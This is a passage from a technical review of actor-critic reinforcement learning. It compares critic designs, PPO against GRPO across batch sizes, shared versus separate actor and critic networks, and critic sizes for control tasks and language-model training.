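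With λ fixed at 0.99, the model learned the small problem set fastest, but its performance on AIME soon declined. With VAPO's formula and α = 0.4, it learned faster than with λ = 1, and the decline was smaller.

The combined recipe is called Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). On about 40,000 problems, it beat an older critic recipe and a group method with 16 answers per question, using the same number of rollouts. It also beat the group method on one 30-billion-parameter model and matched it on another. In the larger tests, bounding the predictions still clearly helped, while leaving the advantages unscaled made only a modest difference. The evidence covers mathematics and answers graded against a written rubric, and the comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the critic.

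### A critic that reasons before it scores

The repairs so far change how the critic learns. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that the critic's design is also a problem. An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and outputs a number in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Judging whether a half-finished proof will succeed may require more steps of computation than one pass allows.

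They tested how well critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters could predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter model would succeed from various points in its answers. The average errors were very similar at every size, and repeated runs of the same critic varied widely. This is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, since a shared weakness in the training could produce the same pattern.

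Their alternative, Generative Actor-Critic, uses a language model that writes out its reasoning, then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because the value of a partial answer depends on which actor will finish it. GPT-5 was a poor critic without training on the actor's results, though its written judgments served as initial examples.

The critic then learns by REINFORCE, with a reward of

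$$1 - (r - \hat v)^2$$

where r is the actor's actual reward and v̂ is the score divided by 10. A score of 7 earns 0.91 if the answer turns out to be correct and 0.51 if it is wrong. On average, the critic earns most by giving the score closest to the true chance of success.

Reasoning critics had lower errors than ordinary critics at every size and improved as they got larger. They picked the best of eight possible next segments of an answer 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance.

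The improvement in the actor was smaller. It averaged 51.9% over six mathematics tests with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. The reasoning critic didn't improve results on some of the tests, and each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. Shan and colleagues wanted to find out what a strong critic could achieve, and left reducing the computation to later work.

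### Critics that see the answer

Another way to help the critic is to give it information the actor doesn't have, as OpenAI did with the robot hand. For language models, Venkatraman and colleagues tried giving the critic reference answers and sibling rollouts, which are other attempts at the same question.

As with the robot hand, the policy gradient stays unbiased only if, given the text so far, the extra information does not depend on the actor's next action, here a token. A reference answer meets this condition, as do independently written sibling answers and their rewards, but the rest of the same answer and its reward do not.

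A fixed reference answer makes the true value of a partial solution easier to estimate, though it doesn't change that value. In one of Venkatraman and colleagues' tests, a model solved a Sudoku by filling in one cell per turn. An ordinary critic had to work out much of the puzzle to tell whether a move was good, while the privileged critic could check the move against the completed grid. The privileged critic did best in all four of their experiments, with the largest gain on Sudoku. In one of the others, which involved predicting what programs do, it received only sibling rollouts and their rewards.

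The team offers a simpler method, TETHER, for critics that start out unreliable. Its baseline is

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho V$$

where b<sub>group</sub> is the average reward of the siblings. If that average is 0.5, the critic predicts 0.9 and ρ is 0.25, the baseline is 0.6. Training starts with ρ = 0 and adjusts it to whatever mixture best predicted recent rewards. Each batch uses a ρ fitted on earlier batches, because fitting it on the same batch would let an answer's own reward into its baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but GRPO's group mean still did better on Sudoku. All these experiments used models of about 4 billion parameters, with two or three runs each, and did not match the total computation used with and without a critic.

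*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) usually shows the critic one successful and one failed sibling, each labelled with its result. If every sibling failed, the critic also receives the correct answer. On five mathematics tests, the paper's 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3%, compared with 43.5% for ordinary PPO and 46.2% for DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model beat DAPO by 2.3 points.

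Sibling rollouts require groups, which bring back the waiting that SAO was designed to avoid. Reference answers avoid this wait, but many tasks lack them, and they can encourage overfitting. When Qi and colleagues gave reference answers to the critic on their small problem set, the actor learned faster, but its AIME score peaked earlier and then fell. On the larger set, the reference answers improved both learning speed and AIME score. When answers were graded by rubric, showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the actor.

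## Matched tests of training with and without a critic

Most comparisons so far between a critic and a group average used a single batch size, and some also changed other parts of the training. Two teams have run more systematic tests. The first applied GRPO, a method from language-model training, to standard control tasks. The second compared the two approaches on both control tasks and language models.

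### GRPO on standard control tasks

In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (November 2025) compared PPO with critic-free training on five simulated tasks. CartPole is a modern version of the 1983 pole-balancer. In Acrobot, a jointed arm must swing itself up, and in MountainCarContinuous, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. HalfCheetah and Humanoid are figures that learn to run or walk. Each system trained for a million steps on eight parallel copies of its task, and they ran every configuration with ten random seeds.

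The critic-free versions kept PPO's clipping but replaced the critic with a simpler baseline or, in one case, no baseline. One version subtracted a random number drawn to match the spread of the returns. Others subtracted a running average of past returns or the mean return of the batch. Another, as in GRPO, subtracted the batch mean and then divided by the standard deviation.

PPO with its critic did much better than the critic-free versions on every task except CartPole. The critic-free versions performed about equally, with most differences within the margin of error. On CartPole they often beat PPO, which tended to reach the maximum score of 500 and then collapse. The team did little tuning, so this result may be unfair to PPO.

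On HalfCheetah, none of the critic-free versions learned anything useful without discounting. GRPO did best there with γ = 0.9, while 0.99 was often best elsewhere. De Oliveira and colleagues think this is because HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks in which an episode can't end early. In the other tasks, ending early through a fall or a reached goal separates good attempts from bad ones, but a HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, and GRPO gives every step the same advantage.

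PPO also updated more often than the versions without a critic. It updated after every 128 steps, while they waited for whole episodes. On HalfCheetah, that gave PPO about 977 rounds of updates and the others 125. PPO did badly on HalfCheetah when it had to wait for whole episodes. Much of the critic's value there may therefore come from letting the system learn before an episode ends, as it did for OpenAI Five.

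Groups of eight generally beat groups of up to 128, even after the same number of updates, although larger groups should give a better baseline. The team suspects the cause was that each group combined episodes with different starting positions, so a low return could just reflect a bad start. When language models are trained with groups, all the answers in a group start from the same question.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Group Policy Gradient* by averaging returns separately at each time step. An action's advantage then depends only on the rewards that follow it, as in REINFORCE. Each run had 200 rounds of updates.

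| Parallel rollouts | HalfCheetah, no critic | HalfCheetah, PPO | LunarLander, no critic | LunarLander, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 736 | 76 | 158 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

PPO was ahead on both tasks with four rollouts and behind on both with 128. The results in between were erratic, and each configuration had only four training seeds.

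PPO kept its lead in a larger test. *GR2PO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar time-step average and trained for 80 to 400 million steps. Its critic-free method learned all three tasks, but PPO scored higher on each, with 6,610 to 6,335 on Ant, 5,965 to 5,024 on Walker2d and 9,484 to 8,331 on Humanoid. A critic is therefore not essential for control, even on a task as hard as Humanoid, but it can still help after long training.

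### Changing the batch size and the use of the critic

The number of rollouts used for each update might explain some of this disagreement. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) systematically varied that number in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Swing up a pendulum, or make HalfCheetah run | Solve a problem in one answer | Complete a job by running commands |
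| Actor | Small two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns and 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Actor updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

PPO and GRPO used the same actor objective, which, much like SAO's, ignores actions whose probability has changed too much. They differed in how they calculated advantages and divided the batch among tasks. GRPO usually made 16 attempts at each task and PPO made one, so a batch of 128 attempts covered eight tasks with GRPO and 128 with PPO.

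Wei and colleagues also varied how much PPO relied on its critic, using VAPO's length-dependent λ. With α = 0.1, the real reward has almost no weight in the estimate for the first action of a long rollout. Its weight is about 14% with α = 0.5 and about 51% with α = 1.5, the setting SAO uses.

To resemble language tasks, the control tasks gave the total reward only at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1. All attempts within a GRPO group started from the same state, which avoided the mismatched groups in de Oliveira's study.

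The next table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO led or tied with PPO. Wei and colleagues counted a difference as a lead only if it was more than twice its standard error.

| Task | PPO with α = 0.1 | PPO with α = 0.5 | PPO with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
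| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
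| Terminal agents | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

PPO usually did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as batches grew. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer, and it needed larger batches on HalfCheetah than on Pendulum. PPO also kept its lead up to larger batch sizes when it relied less on bootstrapping.

In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and by 1.9 with batches of 16, averaged over five tests. The gaps were wider for terminal agents. These are the average scores on two tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, where the model scored 18.0% before training:

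| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's largest lead was 5.9 points, with batches of 512. With batches of 2,048, all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

The critic seems to have helped mainly as a baseline on the control tasks. PPO with λ = 1, which doesn't bootstrap, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size.

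Better predictions from the critic did not necessarily produce a better actor, either. In mathematics, the privileged critic was given the reference answer and a solution. By the last token, it explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. The actors trained with the two critics finished within 0.3 points of each other on the five tests. Venkatraman and colleagues had found a clearer benefit, especially on Sudoku.

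### What the critic costs

A critic takes computation to train but can save computation by reducing the number of rollouts needed. On the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and batches of 128 did about as well as GRPO with batches of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO used 91 GPU-hours and GRPO 342. The PPO estimate excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of that time to this one run would bring its total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

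Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's computation on these tasks, which is why needing fewer rollouts saved so much computation. With batches of 2,048, PPO's critic no longer gave it a higher score than GRPO, which used 18% to 29% less computation.

A critic required similar computing resources in another project. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with PPO and found that updating the critic took 151 seconds of each 582-second step, almost as long as the 160 seconds for the actor. A run of 300 steps took 388 GPU-hours, or 281 if the critic was already trained and stayed frozen.

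Wei's estimates are for an efficient system and exclude idle time, including any time GPUs spend waiting for the slowest rollout in a group. This waiting was one of Z.ai's reasons for dropping GRPO.

However, the comparison may overstate how much compute large batches need. Wei and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for every batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling GRPO's batch at a fixed learning rate increased the number of answers needed to reach a target score by 67%. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size kept that number roughly constant over a wide range of batch sizes. With a higher learning rate, GRPO might have reached the same score on the terminal tasks in fewer than 342 GPU-hours.

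### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the effect of batch size in terms of how closely the gradient from one batch matches the direction of the true policy gradient. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They ignore the gradient's length because common optimizers, such as AdamW, which they used for their language models, largely cancel it out.

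Two numbers roughly measure each method's bias and variance. The first, the alignment c, is the cosine between the method's average gradient over unlimited data and the true gradient. The second, the noise scale ν, is the variance of the gradient from a single rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

Write μ for the method's average gradient. A batch of B rollouts gives μ plus some random noise, and averaging over the batch divides the variance by B. The expected squared length of the batch's gradient is therefore

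$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2\left(1+\frac{\nu}{B}\right)$$

The noise averages to zero, so the part that points along the true gradient still has an average length of c‖μ‖. Dividing this by the typical length of the whole gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces ν/B, but the cosine can never rise above c.

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100 because its critic removes a lot of noise but adds some bias.

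| Rollouts per update | PPO's expected cosine | GRPO's expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The two methods cross where their expected cosines are equal. Squaring both expressions and rearranging gives

$$c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,(B+\nu_{\text{GRPO}}) = c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,(B+\nu_{\text{PPO}})$$

With these numbers, 0.64 × (B + 1,000) = B + 100, so B = 540 / 0.36 = 1,500.

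If PPO bootstraps less, its alignment improves but its noise increases. With c = 0.95 and ν = 300, the crossing point moves to about 6,200. If both methods have c = 1 and PPO has less noise, GRPO approaches PPO but never overtakes it. A harder task that multiplies both noise scales by ten also multiplies the crossing point by ten.

Longer tasks may have noisier gradients when the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, because every action adds its own random term to the gradient. Wei and colleagues show that the variance of REINFORCE in this setting is at most proportional to the number of actions. This is only an upper limit, so they also measured the noise.

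They estimated each control policy's true gradient from about two million rollouts, then calculated c and ν for each method from batches of 65,536. The formula predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes well, with a median error of 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. As episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. On the shortest Pendulum task, there was little noise for a critic to remove, which helps explain why GRPO did so well there.

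On HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and it fell further during training when PPO bootstrapped heavily. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, GRPO had both better alignment and less noise, so a critic doesn't always provide the noise reduction that is supposed to make up for its bias.

### How far the explanation reaches

The same pattern appeared when the actor was a tiny network controlling a simulated runner and when it was a language model typing commands, which is good evidence that a critic plays a similar role in both. The pattern also fits de Oliveira's results, since a critic should help most when a system learns from eight long episodes at a time.

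The evidence for the cause is much stronger in control tasks than in language models, where Wei and colleagues did not measure alignment or noise scale. They did a small gradient check in mathematics, but only to see whether their choice of group size mattered. Language-model training also uses slightly stale data and an optimizer that changes the direction of each update, and both weaken the link between the cosine and actual progress.

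Each language setting used a single starting model. The terminal results come from one training run per configuration, and their margins of error reflect only the variation between repeated tests of the finished model. A second run might have produced a gap considerably different from 5.9 points.

PPO's early lead in the terminal results may also come partly from practising on a wider variety of tasks. With batches of 128, GRPO attempted at most 1,600 of the 14,101 training tasks in its 200 updates, while PPO made enough single attempts to cover them all. GRPO could cover them all only with batches of 2,048, the size at which it caught up. Variety cannot explain the gradient measurements in control, because Wei and colleagues tested both methods on the same batches.

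## One network or two: what actor and critic share

An actor and a critic can share the layers of one neural network.

In AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, the actor and critic share a network body but have separate output heads, and both training objectives update the shared body. In InstructGPT and the 2018 robot hand, the actor and critic are two networks with no shared parameters. In RL Token, a small actor and a small critic both take the output of a large frozen model as input.

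A shared body needs less memory than two separate networks and produces both outputs in one run. Features that help predict reward may also help choose actions. But training on either objective can undo what the network learned from the other.

### Two objectives, one set of parameters

A shared body usually learns from a weighted sum of the two objectives. If g<sub>A</sub> is the direction that improves the actor's objective fastest and g<sub>C</sub> is the same for the critic's, each update moves the shared parameters along

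$$g_A + c\,g_C$$

where c is the weight on the critic. A small step improves an objective only if the dot product of the step with that objective's own direction is positive.

Suppose the body has two parameters, g<sub>A</sub> is (1, 0) and g<sub>C</sub> is (−2, 1). The directions partly conflict, because the actor's direction raises the first parameter and the critic's lowers it.

| Weight c | Combined direction | Effect on the actor | Effect on the critic |
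|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.8, 0.1) | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| 0.45 | (0.1, 0.45) | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 |

Only weights between 0.4 and 0.5 improve both objectives. In a real network the two directions keep changing, so a weight that works early in training may fail later. *Mix and Mask Actor-Critic Methods* (Huh, 2021) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. One objective can dominate the other, or the two can interfere and make competing changes to the same parameters.

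The right weight also depends on the size of the rewards. If the critic starts with predictions near zero, multiplying every reward by 10 makes its errors, and therefore its gradient, about 10 times as large. PPO usually rescales advantages, so the actor's gradient hardly changes. AlphaGo Zero largely avoided this problem. Every game ended with a reward of +1 or −1, so Silver and colleagues could weight the two losses equally.

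### Evidence from games and simulated robots

Silver and colleagues trained joint and separate actor and critic networks on the same stored games, then had each version play using AlphaGo Zero's search with five seconds per move. The joint network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at predicting who would win. It was also about 600 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

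Some of that lead came from speed, since one network can evaluate more positions than two in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought the more important reason was that serving two purposes pushed the shared layers towards generally useful features. The result may not carry over to PPO, because both heads here learned from fixed, stored targets, while PPO's actor learns from noisy advantages on data that change with the policy.

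In the broadest test for PPO-style training, however, separate networks did better than a shared one on four of five simulated robots. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Marcin Andrychowicz, who also worked on the robot hand, and a different group of colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on these robots while varying dozens of design choices.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, tried to keep the benefits of sharing without the interference. Their method, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains an actor and a separate critic. The actor's network also has a spare value head, which is trained only in the auxiliary phase, using

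$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\big(V_{\text{spare}}(s)-\hat V\big)^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi)\right]$$

The first term trains the actor's body to predict value. The second keeps the actor's action probabilities close to what they were before the phase began. The spare head's predictions serve only to improve the body's features.

The team tested PPG on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. PPG needed fewer steps to learn than PPO in nearly every game, even though the PPO version had a shared body and a carefully tuned loss weight. The results come from about three runs per setting.

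PPG also worked almost as well with a single network, as long as the critic's gradient could not reach the shared body during the policy phase. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from training the two objectives at different times, and much less from a second network's extra parameters. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to interference.

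Separating the phases also made it possible to vary how often the actor and critic each reused data. PPO did best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, one pass was almost always enough for the actor, while value training kept improving with up to about six, so PPO's extra passes had apparently been helping its critic.

Cobbe and colleagues found that some sharing was critical in Procgen but is often unnecessary when the input is small. They suspect that sharing matters more with images because the actor has to learn to recognize what is in them before it can act well. That would fit Andrychowicz's result, since simulated robots receive short lists of positions and speeds.

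In 2021 Roberta Raileanu and Rob Fergus gave another reason to separate the two networks in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Two levels of a game can begin with the same situation against different backgrounds, and one can be much shorter than the other. The best first move is then the same in both, but the expected return differs. A critic can predict the difference by recognizing the background. If the actor shares a body with the critic, it may come to rely on the background too, which doesn't help on a new level. Raileanu and Fergus used separate networks and also trained the actor's network to predict advantages.

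### What each network learns to keep

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the two networks learn when nothing forces them to share. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where H is entropy. If a network's features always reveal which of four equally likely levels is being played, they contain two bits of information about the level. If the features are equally likely to occur in every level, they contain none.

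The table compares the features of separate actor and critic networks with those of a shared body, after PPO training on 200 levels of each Procgen game.

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Which steps follow each other | −96% | +324% |

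The critic kept more information about the particular level and how the game unfolds, while the actor kept more about actions and almost nothing about what comes next. The same broad pattern appeared with PPG and with DCPG, a variant from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns a reward for every correct decision, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. To act perfectly, the actor only has to detect whether the current part is defective, while the critic has to track how many parts are left.

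Suppose each correct decision earns 1 and three parts remain. Under perfect play, the value is 3 whether the next part is good or bad. An actor that received only this value could not tell whether the part was defective, and its best policy would be to reject everything so that the episode continues. An actor that knew only whether the part was defective could not work out the value. A shared body has to represent both facts, and if its capacity is limited, representing one may leave too little room for the other.

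The actor also has a reason to ignore which level it is on. The team derives a limit on how much worse a policy does, on average, across all possible levels than on the training levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels, D bounds the size of the returns, and I(Z<sub>A</sub>; L) is the information the actor's features contain about the level. Cutting that information to a quarter halves the limit. The actual gap may be much smaller than the limit, so a lower limit is a reason to expect better generalization but doesn't predict how much better.

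Separate networks performed better than a shared network in these tests, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. However, the training schedules also differed. The shared network made three passes over each batch, while the separate actor made one and the separate critic nine. Some of the improvement may come from the extra critic training, as it did in PPG. The schedule may also explain why separation helped here, when Cobbe and colleagues had found that sharing was crucial on the same games.

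### How a separate critic still affects the actor

Oddly, the table shows that the separate actor's features contained 37% more information about value, although nothing trained the actor to predict value. With separate networks, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantages.

Garcin and colleagues tested whether the actor had become better at extracting value information from its observations or had started visiting situations that contained more of it. They calculated the share of the value information in the agent's observations that reached the actor's features. This share was 89.3% with a shared body and 90.1% with separate networks, a difference well within the margin of error. The observations had become more informative, so the critic was changing which data the system collected.

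These experiments used λ = 0.95, so errors in the critic could change the average update, which a pure baseline cannot do. When the team also gave the critic an additional objective that arranges its features by differences in value, the agent collected observations with more information about value but usually played worse. A change that improves the critic's predictions can therefore harm the actor even when the networks share no parameters.

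### Language models start with something to lose

A language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins, so a bad critic update can damage skills that a randomly initialized network wouldn't have yet. Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the actor and the critic in 2019, but Stiennon and colleagues switched to completely separate networks in 2020 because early critic updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy. In their comparison, the separate networks earned clearly higher rewards but needed more memory.

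In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried to use less memory by freezing one language model and adding adapters, small sets of trainable parameters that modify the output of its layers. One version had separate adapters for the actor and the critic, and another used a single adapter for both. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting models' replies.

| Average win rate against the other methods | Llama, 7 billion parameters | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters |
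|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 48.5% | 43.5% |
| One adapter for both | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Separate adapters | 55.5% | 52.3% |

When the actor and critic shared an adapter, PPO made Llama slightly worse. The drop came entirely from one of the four datasets, answers to technical questions, where the win rate fell from 53.2% to 40.4%. The shared adapter also did much worse than separate adapters on summaries, but about as well on a set of assistant conversations. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that combining the two roles amplified PPO's instability, but they did not test this.

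Three years later, Liang, Feng and colleagues got a fully shared model to work in *SAPO* (2026). Instead of adding a value head, SAPO reserves two entries in the model's vocabulary that the model never writes, and uses the difference between their raw scores as the value. It computes this value before each response, as V, and again afterwards, as Q. Only V is used to compute the advantages. Q is included to train the shared features, and removing it lowered success by 2 to 5 points.

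The team tested SAPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with three training seeds per model.

| Model size | GRPO | PPO with a separate critic | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| 7 billion | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| 14 billion | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |

Sharing did no visible harm here, but the differences between SAPO and PPO are too small to show that it is better. SAPO's success rate was also within 1.3 points of PPO's on WebShop, a simulated online shop. SAPO used 15% to 36% less peak memory, and each round of training on ALFWorld took about 23% less time.

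SAPO gives each value loss a weight of 0.1. A successful attempt earns a reward of 10, so SAPO also divides the critic's targets by 10, then multiplies the predictions by 10 when it calculates advantages. Without this scaling, success fell from 94.6% to 80.5% for the smallest model and from 96.1% to 85.7% for the middle one. The team suspects that learning to predict large values distorts the raw scores the model uses to generate text. The test measured only success, so it supports this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

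Other developers let the critic read the actor's body but stop the critic's gradient from changing it. *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system that uses sound and depth images, does this to prevent interference while the critic is still adjusting to the size of the returns. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) uses a similar two-layer value head for language agents. As with a frozen body, the critic cannot damage the features, but it has to adapt as the actor changes them.

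### How large each part needs to be

Separate networks can also differ in size. Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, start with a problem that one artificial neuron can solve. The agent sees its distance from a goal, o, and should move by exactly that amount, so the ideal action is a = o. The reward is minus the distance that remains:

$$r = -|o - a|$$

The policy is a straight line, but the reward has a sharp peak. A one-neuron actor failed to learn with a one-neuron critic but succeeded with a critic that had two layers of 16 neurons. Anderson had seen the same imbalance on the cart-pole task, where a linear rule could choose which way to push but could not evaluate the states.

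Mysore and colleagues then tested four algorithms on simulated control tasks and simple games. They first found the smallest matching pair of networks that performed acceptably, then kept the critic at that size and shrank the actor. On average, they could remove another 77% of the actor's parameters. In Pong, a PPO actor with two layers of 4 neurons did about as well as one with two layers of 64. There were exceptions, such as PPO on the pendulum task, where the actor could not shrink at all. Andrychowicz's study of 250,000 agents showed the same general pattern. On HalfCheetah, the best actors had 16 to 32 units per layer and the best critics had 256.

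Language-model developers have usually wanted the opposite, a small critic for a large actor. OpenAI did this with its largest InstructGPT, but did not test whether a larger critic would have helped. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested critics of different sizes on mathematics problems. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved an 8-billion-parameter actor, though less than a full-sized critic did. For a 14-billion-parameter actor, a 1.7-billion-parameter critic was too small to give reliable guidance, but a 4-billion-parameter critic worked.

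Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each also worked, once the team trained each on a different half of the answers to every question. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data make almost identical predictions, so averaging them achieves little. Splitting the answers made their errors differ. Averaging the two predictions worked better than taking the lower one, which is what TD3 does for robots. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that overestimation is not the main problem for language-model critics. These are also V critics, so the actor does not search for actions that the critic overrates.

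With two critics of 4 billion parameters, the 14-billion-parameter actor scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO. The method used at least 20% less memory than PPO with a full-sized critic. It also ignores the tokens on which the critics agree most closely, so the improvement does not come from their predictions alone. Splitting the answers requires several attempts at each question, so the method loses the main advantage of single-rollout training over GRPO.

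Larger critics still produced better actors in these tests. Shan and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters predicted success about equally well. The first study measured the actor's final score and the second measured the critic's error, and neither result explains the other.

The results for robots and language models are largely compatible. A control policy can be a simple rule even when its consequences are hard to predict, whereas a language model needs most of its parameters to write at all. The language model's critic also starts with pretrained knowledge of text, while the critics in Mysore's tests had to learn from scratch. A smaller actor reduces the computation needed to run a robot or game character, while a smaller critic reduces computation only during training.

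Interference is a problem in language models as well as games, since developers in both have had to weaken, delay or block the critic's gradient. Learning features from value may help language models less, because a pretrained model already has useful features. None of these studies repeated Garcin's measurements on a language model, so we don't know whether a language critic also specializes in recognizing the particular problem. The comparisons of shared and separate language models stop at 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.2. Wei and colleagues did not vary the size of the actor or critic, so the batch sizes at which they found that GRPO catches up with PPO might change with a smaller or larger critic.

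## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Sharing a network is only one of many ways in which these systems differ. The table compares seven of them.

| System | Actor's output | What the critic predicts, and from what | Source of reward | Length of an episode | Where the policy starts | Critic's role after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | A probability for each move | The game's result, from the board | The rules of the game | About 150 moves in Go | Random play | Scores positions in the search |
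| OpenAI Five | An action and its details, such as a target | Future reward, from what its team can see | The game's result plus bonuses the developers chose | About 20,000 steps | Random play | None |
| Robot hand (2018) | One of 11 movements for each of 20 joint controls | Future reward, from exact simulator values | A formula for progress in turning the block | Up to about 1,000 steps per target | Random movement | None |
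| RL Token | 140 numbers covering ten steps | Future reward, from camera features, the robot's position and the proposed action | A human operator's verdict | 25 to 100 decisions | Proposals from a pretrained robot model | None |
| InstructGPT | A probability for each possible next token | The final score minus the remaining KL penalty, from the text so far | A learned reward model and a KL penalty | One reply | GPT-3 after imitating human replies | None |
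| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A probability for each possible next token | No critic (the group's average reward is the baseline) | A program that checks answers | One answer of up to 65,536 tokens | A pretrained language model | No critic |
| GLM-5.2 | A probability for each possible next token | The final reward, from the text and tool output so far | The outcome of the task | A few turns to hundreds | A pretrained language model | None |

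The systems don't divide neatly into games, robots and chat models. OpenAI Five plays a game but has more in common with the robot hand than with AlphaZero. RL Token controls a robot but starts from a pretrained policy, as chat models do. R1-Zero writes text, but its reward comes from a fixed rule, as AlphaZero's does. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes discrete actions as common in games and continuous ones as typical of robotics, yet the robot hand chose from a short list of movements for each joint.

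### Three levels of similarity

The claim that these systems share one architecture could refer to their division of roles, their update equations or their networks.

| System | Actor and critic roles | PPO's actor update with GAE | Network design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | No, the actor imitates a search | Convolutional, shared body |
| OpenAI Five | Yes | Yes | LSTM, shared body |
| Robot hand (2018) | Yes | Yes | LSTMs, separate |
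| RL Token | Yes | No, the actor follows a Q critic's slope | Small layered networks, separate |
| InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Transformers, separate |
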